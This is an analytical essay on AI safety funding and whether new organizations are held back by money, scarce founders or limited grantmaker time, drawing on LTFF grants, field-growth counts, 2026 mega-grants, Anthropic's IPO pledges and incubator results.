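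The size of the shortfall also limits how many more organizations could have started. The missing $4.1 million would have covered fewer than three seed grants the size of Apollo Research's. But some organizations start with much less. In July 2023, the LTFF gave $98,000 to Palisade Research, a new group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The grant covered six months of pay for its founder, Jeffrey Ladish, and operating costs while the group prepared demonstrations for policymakers and applied for charitable status. The $4.1 million would have covered about 42 grants of that size, although there is no evidence that 42 such founders were waiting.

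The LTFF funded Palisade about two months before the fund's bar peaked, so even then it did not refuse every new organization. In December 2023, it gave WhiteBox Research $61,460 to try out a training program in Manila. The next month, it gave an anonymous applicant $27,450 for three months of research aimed at eventually founding an organization or company.

### Fewer grants now, fewer founders later

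The shortage could have had a larger effect by reducing the number of people ready to found organizations later. Someone without a reputation can rarely get a seed grant. A few months of paid research give them time to produce results, find collaborators and learn whether they have an idea worth building an organization around. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one commenter argued that people grantmakers already know are more likely to start organizations, while others have a better chance of funding if they apply for small grants as independent researchers. Without small grants, some of these researchers may never become known to grantmakers.

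One of the fund's own grants started a chain of this kind. In February 2022, the fund gave $200,000 to three software engineers who were building Manifold Markets, a forecasting website. Zhang recommended the grant mainly to get a strong team working on important problems, and was less concerned with whether the website was the best use of their time. The team later branched out into regranting, and one of its members, Austin Chen, co-founded Manifund, which was funding other people's projects by summer 2023. In June 2023, Zhang was still broadly glad about the grant, but noted that $200,000 was arguably much more costly to the field than it had been a year earlier. A similar team applying that summer would have found it much harder to get a grant.

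At its earlier pace, the LTFF would have made about 225 grants in the 11 months from May 2023, 84 more than the 141 it made. As a rough estimate, the field lost about eight new organizations if one in ten of those missing grants would have led to one, and fewer than two if one in fifty would have. MATS reports a rate of one in ten for its carefully selected older alumni, so the rate for the LTFF's weakest grants was probably lower. Some of the people the LTFF rejected would also have found money elsewhere or founded something anyway.

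The LTFF cut its lowest-rated projects first, which would reduce the losses further if it could tell who was likely to become a founder. But early projects are hard to rank. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing and a few successes to justify the rest. If nobody can identify those few in advance, cutting the lowest-rated projects sometimes removes one of them. The effect of the cuts on founding would also appear a year or more later, so most of it would not show up in the number of organizations that started in 2023.

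### Who paid for groups that started in 2023

Apollo Research raised its first money in the middle of the shortage. It launched in May 2023 and, by its own account, soon had $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 from SFF's speculators and less than $200,000 from others. This was enough to support its existing team for about a year.

Apollo estimated that it could spend $5 million to $7 million productively in its first year, so its initial funding covered between 30 and 45 percent of what it wanted. It compared itself with Redwood, which started with about $10 million in 2021. Although Redwood paid salaries closer to those of large technology companies, and Apollo may have overestimated how fast it could grow, the comparison suggests that founders in 2023 had to start smaller than the best-funded founders before the FTX collapse.

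Apollo's early popularity made its funding gap harder to close. Apollo said several funders had assumed that someone else had covered its remaining needs, or wanted to give less because they expected others to give more. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* records that three of its regrantors gave Apollo $335,000 between August and December 2023. This was more than half of the amount Apollo had requested to hire three more researchers, but it came after the two large institutions had made the launch possible.

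Apollo is strong evidence against the claim that no new organization could raise money in 2023, but weaker evidence about founders with smaller teams and vaguer plans, most of whom could not expect Open Philanthropy to fund their first year.

Timaeus, a research group that uses mathematics to study how neural networks develop during training, shows how a smaller group could begin. Four Manifund regrantors provided its first $143,000 in August 2023, and the LTFF added $100,000 for salaries and contractors the following April. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, its largest AI safety grant so far. Missing the 2023 funding could have prevented this growth, but Manifund, a new funder, funded Timaeus while the LTFF was short of money.

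These groups all found funding, so they cannot show how many others failed to. A list of teams that the LTFF wanted to fund but could not afford would be much better evidence. During the shortage, a reader asked the fund's managers to publish one so that other donors could fund those teams. A manager gave an invented example of an anonymous entry, and the fund later published hypothetical applications just below its funding bar. These examples illustrate the kinds of projects that were not getting funded, but not how many real teams gave up on starting an organization.

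### After the shortage

The LTFF's funding bar peaked around September 2023 and then fell. By December 21, individuals had given enough to use up Open Philanthropy's match, which added two dollars for each dollar they donated. They had therefore given at least $1.75 million, or at least $5.25 million with the match. That was close to the fund's $6.2 million target, well before the six months were over.

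When Zhang and colleagues reported on the following spring's grants, the bar was back to about its level in early 2023. The fund had recovered from its own cash shortage, but the bar was still higher than before the FTX collapse. After May 2023, Open Philanthropy made two more grants to EA Funds, totaling $5,026,513, for the LTFF, its sister fund and their operating costs. Some or all of this may have been the matching money.

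Zhang joined EA Funds full-time and wanted to find institutions and larger individual donors who could make the LTFF's income steadier. The fund closed in August 2026 because its managers decided to step back. They wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they did not want to hand the fund to a new team because donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money well. Since 2017, the fund had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million.

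The LTFF no longer has a budget for new applicants, and its managers are giving away what remains. Some managers plan to keep making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a separate fund for AI safety projects. The Transformative AI Fund has taken over much of the LTFF's role for early projects and is more explicitly interested in new organizations than the LTFF was in 2023.

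EA Funds launched the Risks and Resilience Fund with a seed grant of only about $1 million, as much as the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had wanted to give out every month during the shortage. That would pay for 40 grants of $25,000 or about seven of $150,000. EA Funds thinks the new fund could use several times as much well, and is asking donors for more. The new fund cannot count on keeping all of the LTFF's supporters. Giving What We Can recommends charities and funds to donors, and its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that it will not rely on its old evaluation of the LTFF because the new fund has a different team and scope.

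## Whether founding has followed the money

AI safety funding fell after FTX collapsed and grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, which gives a rough test of both explanations. If a lack of money was stopping capable founders, fewer organizations should have started during the shortage and more once funding recovered. If founders were scarce, the number of new organizations should have changed little. The extra money would mostly have made existing organizations larger, and funders would have gone looking for founders.

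### Giving and founding since 2022

Stephen McAleese has compiled figures on both money and organizations. His *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, counts grants meant to reduce risks from advanced AI and leaves out subjects such as privacy, fairness and jobs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 70 technical groups and about 45 that work on policy, advocacy and similar subjects, with the year each one started. The lists include university groups, government bodies and companies as well as nonprofits.

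The table adds up giving by Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF. The 2025 figure comes from Manifund.

| Year | Giving by the three funders | New technical groups | New non-technical groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $93 million | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | about $80 million | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | about $81 million | 15 | 11 |
| 2025 | about $440 million | 5 by September | 2 by September |

The 2022 figure combines several counts and includes SFF's grants to other causes. It leaves out about $32 million that the FTX Future Fund gave to AI safety between February and August of that year. With FTX included, giving fell by about a third from 2022 to 2023, then stayed flat for a year.

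Part of the jump in 2025 comes from a change of definition, since Manifund counted all public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, which cover more than McAleese's definition does. Grants from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team are easier to compare from year to year, and they rose from $46 million to $157 million. Estimates for a single year can also differ widely. McAleese estimated AI safety funding from all sources in 2024 at $111.2 million, while Open Philanthropy's comparison with climate giving implies at least four times as much.

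The number of new technical groups dipped in 2023, but the number of new non-technical groups rose. Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety are on both the technical and non-technical lists for 2022, and the UK's AI Security Institute is on both for 2023. Counting each of them once gives 16 new organizations in each year.

The dip in technical groups came mostly from universities, where a professor can start a research group without a seed grant. Six of the 14 technical groups from 2022 belong to universities or their students. Excluding such groups and the government's AI Security Institute, there were 8 new technical groups in 2022 and 8 or 9 in 2023, depending on how a research group in Prague is classified.

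The same sorting leaves 13 groups in 2024, but at least five are companies, including Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, and Gray Swan AI, which works on their security. Without companies, the counts for the three years are roughly 6, 8 and 8, so new nonprofits doing technical research did not become rarer as the money shrank. This is evidence against the shortage having a large effect, but the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate one. If 8 new groups a year is typical, chance alone could easily produce 5 in one year and 11 in another.

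McAleese's lists also have gaps. He found organizations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. This method tends to miss groups that have disappeared. Of the 53 technical groups he lists as starting in 2021 or later, only one had closed, which is implausibly few for new organizations.

Small new groups are easy to miss too. Of the eleven organizations in Catalyze Impact's first incubator program, only Luthien is on either list. A commenter from a university research center noted that many Chinese groups were also missing. Omitting new groups makes the growth in founding look slower than it was, the opposite of the effect of omitting failed ones. Some founding dates may also be a year off. McAleese gives 2024 for Palisade Research, but the LTFF was already funding it as a new group in July 2023.

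The time between a grant and a launch also varies. Open Philanthropy recommended Apollo Research's seed grant about a month after Apollo launched, while Rob Long founded Eleos AI a year after his first small grant. Catalyze Impact received $30,000 from Lightspeed Grants in August 2023 and began its first full program in November 2024. If similar delays are common, the money funders gave out in 2025 could lead to new organizations any time from 2025 to 2027.

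McAleese's count stops in September 2025, before most of that money could have had an effect. A commenter thought the technical field's growth was already leveling off, but McAleese replied that the year was not over. McAleese estimated that the number of technical organizations had been growing by 24 percent a year and their staff by 21 percent. Until then, the field had grown at least as much by adding organizations as by enlarging old ones, which we would not expect if founders were severely scarce.

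### Who received the largest grants

According to Manifund's estimates, AI safety funders gave about $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. If this money brought in many new founders, one might expect some of the largest grants to go to them.

The largest grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit that wants to use AI to speed up alignment research, especially its theory. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation, unusually fast for such a large commitment.

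Resolution could be counted as a new organization or as a partial continuation of an older one. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the organization's founding to June 2026, a month before the funding was announced. But Timaeus, which had been doing research since 2023, merged into it, so Coefficient Giving was partly funding an existing team.

Redwood Research is clearly an established group. It received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood in 2026, which may overlap with this grant. Epoch AI, which got $68 million, started in 2022. The clearest example of a large grant to a new founder is the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute, but he was already a famous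 mathematician.

Together, the grants to Resolution, Redwood, Epoch and Tsimerman come to about $308 million, counting only the 2026 figure for Redwood. About 55 percent of this money went to new organizations if Resolution counts as new, but only about 3 percent if it counts as a continuation of Timaeus. These grants are among the most publicized, so they may not be typical. They all went to people who had already proved themselves in research, in AI safety or elsewhere.

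Both explanations predict this pattern. If founders are scarce, a funder with $1 billion to give away will put much of it into the few groups whose leaders it trusts. If grantmakers are short of time, they will favor large grants to people they already know.

Coefficient Giving was willing to pay for a larger staff at Resolution but made some of its grant conditional on whether Resolution could hire one. This suggests that a shortage of suitable hires may limit Resolution's growth more than a shortage of money does, though it is evidence about employees rather than founders. Resolution also pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer. A researcher who might have started a small lab in 2023 now has a well-paid alternative, so large grants to existing groups could reduce the number of new ones.

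Average grant sizes suggest that much of the new money never reaches people at an early stage. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's 226 public AI safety grants averaged about $1.8 million, and SFF's 89 averaged about $390,000. Manifund's 234 grants averaged about $26,000 and totaled 1.5 percent as much as Coefficient Giving's.

*We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of funding opportunities, says that established funders are well suited to larger grants and to people they already know, but that many early projects fall below their minimum size or outside their networks. The people building the database want to fill this gap, so they have a reason to emphasize it, but Manifund's figures support their claim. Total funding can therefore triple with little benefit to a founder who needs $30,000.

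Resolution's grant may slightly reduce the concentration of funding decisions. It includes a small budget for funding alignment research elsewhere, so some of Coefficient Giving's money will reach people its own grantmakers did not choose. But Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, and a group with a budget this large would struggle to replace it. Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results.

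### Project Tailwind

If new founders do not appear on their own as funding grows, a funder can advertise for them, as Coefficient Giving did in September 2026 with Project Tailwind. *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with other industries whose failures can do serious harm. Aviation has accident investigators, medicine has regulators for drug trials, and finance has independent auditors. Coefficient Giving wants founders to build institutions of this kind for AI.

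Tailwind's website lists projects that Coefficient Giving would like someone to start, but founders can propose their own. Luke Muehlhauser's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, from nine months earlier, shows what Coefficient Giving thought was missing. Besides better security, treaty verification and incident reporting, he wanted projects to:

- improve the written specifications for how AI models should behave;
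- detect dangerous behavior by AI systems in everyday use;
- help companies and countries calm a crisis before it escalates.

Tailwind offers the pre-seed and seed grants that an Apollo-sized group would need, and Coefficient Giving will also consider "scale" grants of $20 million to more than $200 million, including for new organizations with exceptional founders. A team that makes good progress with pre-seed money can apply for a seed grant within three months. Companies can apply if they are public benefit corporations. Founders outside the United States can also apply, but they may wait longer for their money.

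Coefficient Giving's process is much faster than usual. It invites promising candidates to submit a proposal, and the strongest can go straight to a short pitch meeting. It then aims to decide and pay quickly.

It handles the volume by automatically rejecting submissions that do not directly concern catastrophic risks from AI or that its software identifies as written by AI. It does not promise everyone a reply and may stop taking submissions if too many arrive. The filters save grantmakers time, but they could also reject a capable founder who used AI to tidy up a proposal.

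Coefficient Giving is also sending out talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and holding pitch days with other organizations. These efforts suggest it believes few good founders are already waiting for money, but it may believe this partly because its earlier procedures kept some founders away.

Tailwind's results would be better evidence, because it offers the ample money and quick decisions needed for a fair test of founder scarcity. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published how many people applied to Tailwind or how many grants it made. The program also opened in September, so it could hardly have produced many working organizations by December.

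### Promised money and spent money

Some forecasts of future AI safety funding are far higher than any past level. Most of that money is still in shares that the donors cannot yet sell, so it cannot explain how many organizations have started so far.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at that price. But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing describes these pledges as statements of intent that are not legally binding. The founders have not decided when to give, how much or to whom, and they may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares.

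Anthropic has also set up a Public Benefit Fund, and it matches shares that employees pledge to charity with up to three shares for each one pledged. The table shows how much of this money has been transferred.

| Source | Approximate value | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not legally binding |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Fund holds the shares but has announced no timetable for giving |
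| Employees' pledges | $23 billion at $95 a share | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
| Anthropic's match for employees | $53 billion at $95 a share | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| Gifts to Public First Action | $40 million | Given in 2026 |

The part of Anthropic's giving most relevant to AI safety is the $40 million that went to a single advocacy group, Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to study and address AI's effects on work and $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, but neither commitment provides seed grants for AI safety organizations. The first $500,000 of the Bay Area money went to a food bank and three other local charities.

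Much of the employees' money may also go to other causes. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes charities working on global poverty and animal welfare that are preparing for it too. Employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, which give them the tax benefit immediately but do not require annual payouts. Kumar Garg, whose organization matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that deploying philanthropic money is hard and "not an automatic step."

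Alexander Berger's figure of about $40 billion a year refers to possible new giving to all causes, of which AI safety would get an unknown share. It is based on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who calculated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent 10 percent of this each year, they would give $37 billion, which Berger rounded up. He pointed out that this was less than 10 percent of American philanthropy.

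Even one percent of $40 billion would be $400 million, as much as Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants in 2025. The listing could also produce more founders, since some Anthropic employees will soon be able to live without a salary. If more organizations start in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was donors' money or employees no longer needing a salary.

Funders' actual spending has grown by less, but that growth is better established. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, over 50 percent more than in 2024. More than $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice the 2024 amount. As of September 2026, it was on course to give about $2 billion that year.

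Longview's reported total of directed funding rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026, and Manifund doubled that increase to forecast about $350 million for the year. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million for AI safety and related work is also partly a forecast. The foundation had announced $130 million in grants by the middle of the year, and some of its money is for biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

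### Founders with other backers

Founders can also turn to incubators, investors and governments. If these regularly produce good organizations that the large AI safety funders missed, capable founders must have been available.

Halcyon Futures has the strongest reported figures. According to Granted AI, a directory of grants, it has helped start 20 organizations that together raised more than $350 million within 24 months. The average is over $17.5 million each, though a few large investments could make up most of the total. The directory does not separate donations from investments or record how many of the organizations have closed.

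Halcyon works with people from business, policy and universities, many of whom probably had good reputations before they became founders. Its results could mean that the field's funders underestimated how many capable founders there are outside its usual networks. They could also mean that people with strong reputations are rare and have little trouble raising money.

Catalyze Impact worked with less established founders and much smaller sums. In late 2023, its *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* asked for $635,000 for a program in the first half of 2024, or at least $260,000 for a reduced version. By mid-2024, about 130 people had expressed interest, but Catalyze had raised only about $130,000. The program began that November. Catalyze also had to hire staff, but the shortfall and late start are fairly direct evidence that a lack of money delayed an effort to produce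 founders.

Eleven organizations took part. Before the program, Catalyze had hoped that at least 30 percent of its organizations would each raise more than $1 million within a year, which would mean four of the eleven. A few months after it ended, Catalyze highlighted three promising examples:

- Luthien, which is turning Redwood's research on AI control into usable software, had raised nearly $190,000.
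- Coordinal Research, which uses AI to automate safety research, had raised $110,000.
- Wiser Human, which studies how AI systems might get around safeguards, had raised $15,000.

These sums were well below the target, though the year was not over. They were also less than some founders wanted, as Catalyze Impact had listed Luthien as seeking $500,000 and Wiser Human as seeking $400,000. The low totals could mean that donors lacked money or doubted the plans. Coordinal's two founders had each been working on a separate organization during the program, so the original eleven organizations had apparently become ten.

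Participants estimated that the program had brought their founding forward by about 11 months on average. Ronak Mehta, one of Coordinal's founders, could not imagine the organization existing without the program. People often overestimate such effects soon after a program they enjoyed, but these answers suggest that some potential founders need partners, advice and contacts as well as money. If so, a fairly cheap program can increase the supply of founders.

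In *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*, the incubator Catalyze Impact tells donors that $50,000 to $300,000 can be enough to launch an organization. It offers them three to six proposals per round. At that rate, a network of small donors can help individual founders but is unlikely to change the total number of organizations much.

Seldon Labs invests in companies that work on AI safety and security. The companies in its first group, which included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, together raised more than $10 million, and some won contracts with xAI and Anthropic. In an appeal for money to continue, Seldon's founders said the program could fail if it did not attract enough top applicants, for example because promising founders joined AI companies instead. Seldon's founders did not report that this had happened, but the risk they described suggests that founders could be hard to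 find even when investors have money.

Investors have been funding companies with AI safety teams for years. Conjecture, for example, started in 2022 and raised $25 million. On McAleese's list, the number of new companies rose in 2024 while the number of new technical nonprofits stayed about the same. This fits the funding explanation, because investors were investing heavily in AI while the main philanthropic funders were giving no more than the year before. But founders can get rich only by starting a company, so the difference could also come from what they were willing to start. The comparison includes only five or six companies, which is too few to establish either explanation.

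Governments can create organizations without waiting for a founder to ask for funding. In April 2023, during the philanthropic shortage, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. McAleese estimated that about 75 people worked on AI safety there in 2025, more than at any independent organization on his lists. Berger told Smith that such institutes have had trouble keeping staff, a problem that a large budget alone does not solve.

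The AI Security Institute also funds outside researchers. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the first grants from the institute's Alignment Project, which has £27 million in total. If all of it went to these 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, enough to start a small organization. But the grants are for research projects, and a professor who receives one can hire two people and stay at the university. The grants show that many people can lead a project the institute considers worth funding, but they don't show whether those people want to run an organization.

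### The December 2026 co-founding sprint

A program that began in San Francisco in December 2026 suggests that the number of willing founders depends on how someone looks for them. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes the program, which aimed to help people find a co-founder and start an AI safety organization. After learning that they had funding, the organizers decided to launch within a week, before they had designed the program.

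The organizers told everyone they knew and advertised as widely as they could, but in the first two days they got only five sign-ups, three of them spam. They then emailed people they thought would be suitable, and within days they had 30 participants and were turning away others they considered talented. The emails also brought in the most capable people. The early sign-ups were therefore a poor measure of how many people wanted to start an AI safety organization.

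This resembles Muehlhauser's experience with active grantmaking and is evidence against the idea that hardly anyone is willing to become a founder. It also weakens the simplest version of the funding explanation, since announcing a funded program attracted almost nobody until the organizers contacted people directly. However, the public advertisements had been up for only a few days, and an organizer excited about a new program may judge its participants too favorably.

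Signing up for a two-week program is also much easier than leaving a job. Thirty people could form at most 15 pairs, which is the number of technical groups McAleese lists for all of 2024. Catalyze had aimed for at least 60% of its participants to be working with a co-founder from the program four months after it ended. If the sprint met the same target, about nine pairs would remain in the spring of 2027, and each would still have to raise its first year's budget.

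## Why the explanations are hard to tell apart

The December 2026 sprint seemed to attract little interest until its organizers emailed people directly. The organizers then knew of more people able to start an organization, though the total number of such people had hardly changed that week. Funders likewise see only the teams that apply, so they can't tell whether capable teams are scarce or just not applying.

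### Three limits in an invented example

The number of organizations that start is the smallest of *T* (the teams that are ready), *G* (the teams staff can handle) and *M* (the grants the money covers). In an invented example, 20 teams are ready, staff have time for 8 and the money covers 15 grants, so 8 organizations start.

Adding a team or more money would not increase the number of new organizations, because 12 teams are already waiting and the funder ends the year with enough money for seven more grants. Hiring a grantmaker who can handle four teams would raise the number of new organizations to 12. A second hire would raise it only to 15, because the money would run out, and a third would add nothing. With all three in place, money is the limit, and each extra seed grant adds an organization until all 20 teams have started. The claim that the field does not need more money is therefore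 true at first but false once the funder has hired two grantmakers.

With the original staff, refusals might also discourage teams from applying again. If the funder turns away 12 of the 20 teams in the first year and only 10 of the 20 apply in the second, it still funds 8. Hiring another grantmaker would then add two organizations instead of four. The funder could reasonably conclude that it has nearly enough staff and that founders are scarce, although 20 capable teams still exist.

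If only a share *a* of the capable teams apply, the formula becomes

*N* = min(*aT*, *G*, *M*).

In this example, the funder sees that 10 teams apply (*aT* = 10), but cannot tell whether there are 10 teams and all of them apply or 20 teams and half of them apply.

Some discouraged teams might apply if they knew their chances. If the number of applicants falls from 20 to 10, each team's chance of a grant rises from 40 to 80 percent. But teams rarely have these figures. The funder may also respond to having fewer applicants by moving a grantmaker to other work. If it then has time to fund only five teams, the chance falls to 50 percent.

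The table shows three invented funders that each fund 8 organizations and end the year with money for 7 more.

| Situation | Capable teams | Teams that apply | Teams staff can handle | Grants the money covers | Organizations that start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few founders | 8 | 8 | 20 | 15 | 8 |
| Few grantmakers | 20 | 20 | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| Discouraged founders | 20 | 8 | 20 | 15 | 8 |

When grantmakers are scarce, staff can see the backlog of applications. But a funder with few founders and a funder with discouraged founders would both record eight applications, eight grants, spare staff time and unspent money. More careful records would not distinguish the two cases. Someone would have to look for the 12 missing teams, or change the offer and see who responds.

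### How one shortage produces another

In 2023, Hobbhahn suspected that funders were waiting for proposals while founders were waiting for money. Such a stand-off can sustain itself, because a funder that expects few proposals has little reason to hire a grantmaker or open a call, and an engineer who sees no call has little reason to leave a job and write a proposal. With the same people and money, many organizations could form if each side expected the other to act, but almost none if neither did.

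In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn was "pretty sure" that more people would try to start a group if Open Philanthropy or SFF offered a starter grant through a fast process. Kidd complained in *AI safety undervalues founders* that Open Philanthropy's funding calls technically allowed applications from new organizations but were presented with an emphasis on individuals. If so, some founders may not have applied for money that was open to them.

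A search at Open Philanthropy shows how hard it is for a funder to recognize a stand-off. Peter Favaloro, who was then building its new technical team, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical grants for a year or two. But when he and his colleagues looked for what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised to find so few "excellent, shovel-ready" grants. This supports the founder-scarcity explanation, and it is more credible because Favaloro was about to recruit and a backlog of good projects would have helped his case.

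However, a project is ready to fund only if someone has already planned it, usually without pay. Potential founders had little reason to do this while Cotra was holding off on open calls. The search may have found few projects either because few people could lead one or because few thought it was worth preparing one.

A change in funding can look like a change in talent, because who counts as a founder depends on the funding bar. When Open Philanthropy raised its bar after FTX collapsed, some people who were as able as before no longer qualified for funding. If more money later lowers the bar, the number of "credible teams" will rise even if nobody new enters the field.

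People in the field also disagree about what makes a team credible. One commenter on Kidd's post thought MATS had dropped nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems in technical alignment and replaced them with mentors working on easy but useless problems. Kidd thought MATS had raised its standards with every program for four years. Kidd and the commenter would probably find very different numbers of good founders in the same set of proposals.

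Small early grants can change who later looks like a founder. Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade* describes a study of scientists who narrowly won or missed a grant. Of the winners, 60 percent entered later contests, compared with 40 percent of those who just missed out. Reviewers also rated past winners more highly. If the 12 refused teams in the invented example behaved like the scientists who just missed out, only about five would apply again.

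*Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science*, an announcement from the research-funding institute RoRI, describes the same advantage for early winners across several funders and countries. But *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that, among British medical researchers, an early grant led to more research income but no other overall difference in academic output, although women who won did improve their citations and influence. A funder that looks for a track record of grants may therefore be selecting partly for earlier luck.

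However, a refusal does not end every career. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compares applicants to the US National Institutes of Health who just missed a grant with those who just won one. The near-misses received an average of $290,000 less from the agency over the next five years, but the difference then disappeared, and they later outperformed the winners. But a scientist with a university post can keep working and apply again, while a would-be founder who takes a job at an AI company may never return to the idea.

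Uncertain funding is also likely to put off people with good alternatives first. If an engineer sees a 50 percent chance of a seed grant and then a 60 percent chance of a renewal, the chance of still being funded in the second year is 30 percent. Someone between jobs might accept those odds, but someone with an offer from Anthropic probably would not. The remaining applicants would then be weaker on average, which could make funders more cautious and lower the odds further.

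Some scientists in *To Apply or Not to Apply*, a survey of researchers who write grant applications, describe giving up on applying. One applied to the US National Science Foundation four years in a row, was mostly told that the proposal had merit but money was tight, and then stopped. Another, a university department head who was still doing research, did not think applying was worth the time. Both were capable enough to hold senior posts, but a funder that counted only applications would have missed them.

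### Why the usual evidence misleads

All three invented funders in the table have money left over, so unspent money does not by itself show that founders or grantmakers are scarce, though it is often a sign that they are. Funders can also save on purpose. In the comments on Hobbhahn's post, Linch Zhang of the LTFF wondered whether Open Philanthropy was saving money to spend quickly just before AI became extremely powerful. The size of a donor's fortune is even less informative. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety over several years, but that money cannot fund seed grants until they give it.

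Large numbers of rejected applicants are not clear evidence of unused founders either. Kidd pointed to the falling acceptance rate at MATS. The commenter who had worked on LTFF grants replied that this was what one would expect if more people were learning to look good to the selectors. Such applicants can also use up grantmakers' time. If checking 40 weak proposals takes as long as assessing four good teams, the funder in the first example can assess only four good teams instead of eight. Attracting more applicants would then reduce the number of organizations that start.

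Another commenter asked why AI safety jobs paid so much if so many good people wanted them. High salaries could mean that employers struggle to find particular skills, even with hundreds of applicants, or that AI companies pay more. We can learn little about founders from these salaries, because founders mostly set their own pay out of a grant.

Founders' complaints have the opposite bias from funders' records. One applicant to the LTFF in 2023 waited about ten weeks for a rejection, received no feedback or questions, and doubted that the fund had understood the plan. A second applicant had a similar experience and thought people were becoming pessimistic about newcomers with untested theories. Both accounts are good evidence that decisions were slow and uninformative. But applicants tend to believe in their own plans, and without feedback they cannot tell whether a grantmaker lacked money,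 lacked time or thought the idea was bad. Complaints also leave out some of the people who were discouraged, because those who gave up before applying seldom post about it.

Funders know more about proposals, but their statements often come with a request for what they need at the time. Coefficient Giving called talent the bottleneck when it was asking for founders, and its own staff's time the main limit when it was hiring grantmakers. It wrote that there were more promising projects than people to work on them when it was directing readers to jobs and training. According to Smith, people also expect Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main channels for new AI wealth, which gives it a reason to persuade donors that they need its advice.

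The other main sources have interests too. Kidd and Hobbhahn had both helped build organizations of the kind they wanted funders to support, and the LTFF's managers were raising money when they said the fund was short of it. Leaders of established organizations, who tend to say talent is scarce, would have to compete with new organizations for staff.

Statements that cut against a speaker's interest are more useful, such as Favaloro's surprise at the lack of ready projects. Another example is Zhang's prediction that even with much more money, the LTFF would prioritize individual researchers over most new organizations, which was unlikely to appeal to donors who wanted more organizations.

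### One limit or several

Accurate witnesses could disagree if they work on different parts of the field. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 teams want to start technical labs and 3 want to start policy groups. Technical grantmakers have time to handle 4 teams, policy grantmakers have time for 9, and there is money for 20 grants. Only 7 organizations start, 4 technical and 3 policy, even though there are 13 teams in total and enough staff time for 13. The technical side needs more grantmakers, the policy side needs more founders, and more money would help neither.

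The main obstacle to new organizations may differ across the field. For much of 2023, technical labs had to get large grants from a one-person team at Open Philanthropy, so that team's staff time was probably a serious limit for them. In policy, Muehlhauser's long search for right-of-center groups suggests there were too few founders, but his team's open call brought in more strong applications than it could handle. A single explanation may not fit even policy as a whole.

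The founder of a training program can rely on mentors for research ideas, so more people may be able to start one than a lab. A lack of money limited at least one such effort, Catalyze Impact's first program. Kidd thinks training programs and incubators arrived late and still have lower status than the research organizations they helped create, which would also make people less willing to start them.

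The limiting factor can also depend on the size of the grant. In 2023, the LTFF was short of money for grants of tens of thousands of dollars, while Open Philanthropy could still pay $1.5 million to Apollo. A seed grant of that size takes a long investigation, so grantmakers' time matters more. Above $20 million, the difficulty may be finding a team that can spend the money well. Coefficient Giving made most of its global catastrophic risk grants above that amount in 2026. Several things changed together, including its approval rules, its view of how soon powerful AI would arrive and the maturity of its grantees, so it is unclear from the increase which one had been the limiting factor.

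The main constraint on a single fund can change quickly. Zhang wrote in 2023 that the Long-Term Future Fund had historically lacked some mix of grantmakers' time and good applications, but that its two biggest constraints had become money and strategic vision. A founder rejected before that change and one rejected after it could honestly give different explanations for their rejections.

### Tests that could separate them

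One test is to compare what later happens to teams that a funder narrowly rejected and teams it narrowly funded. If the rejected teams start organizations anyway, the rejection did not stop them. If they give up while the funded teams do well, the rejection probably stopped capable founders. If the funded teams do badly, the funder had probably run out of good teams near its cutoff.

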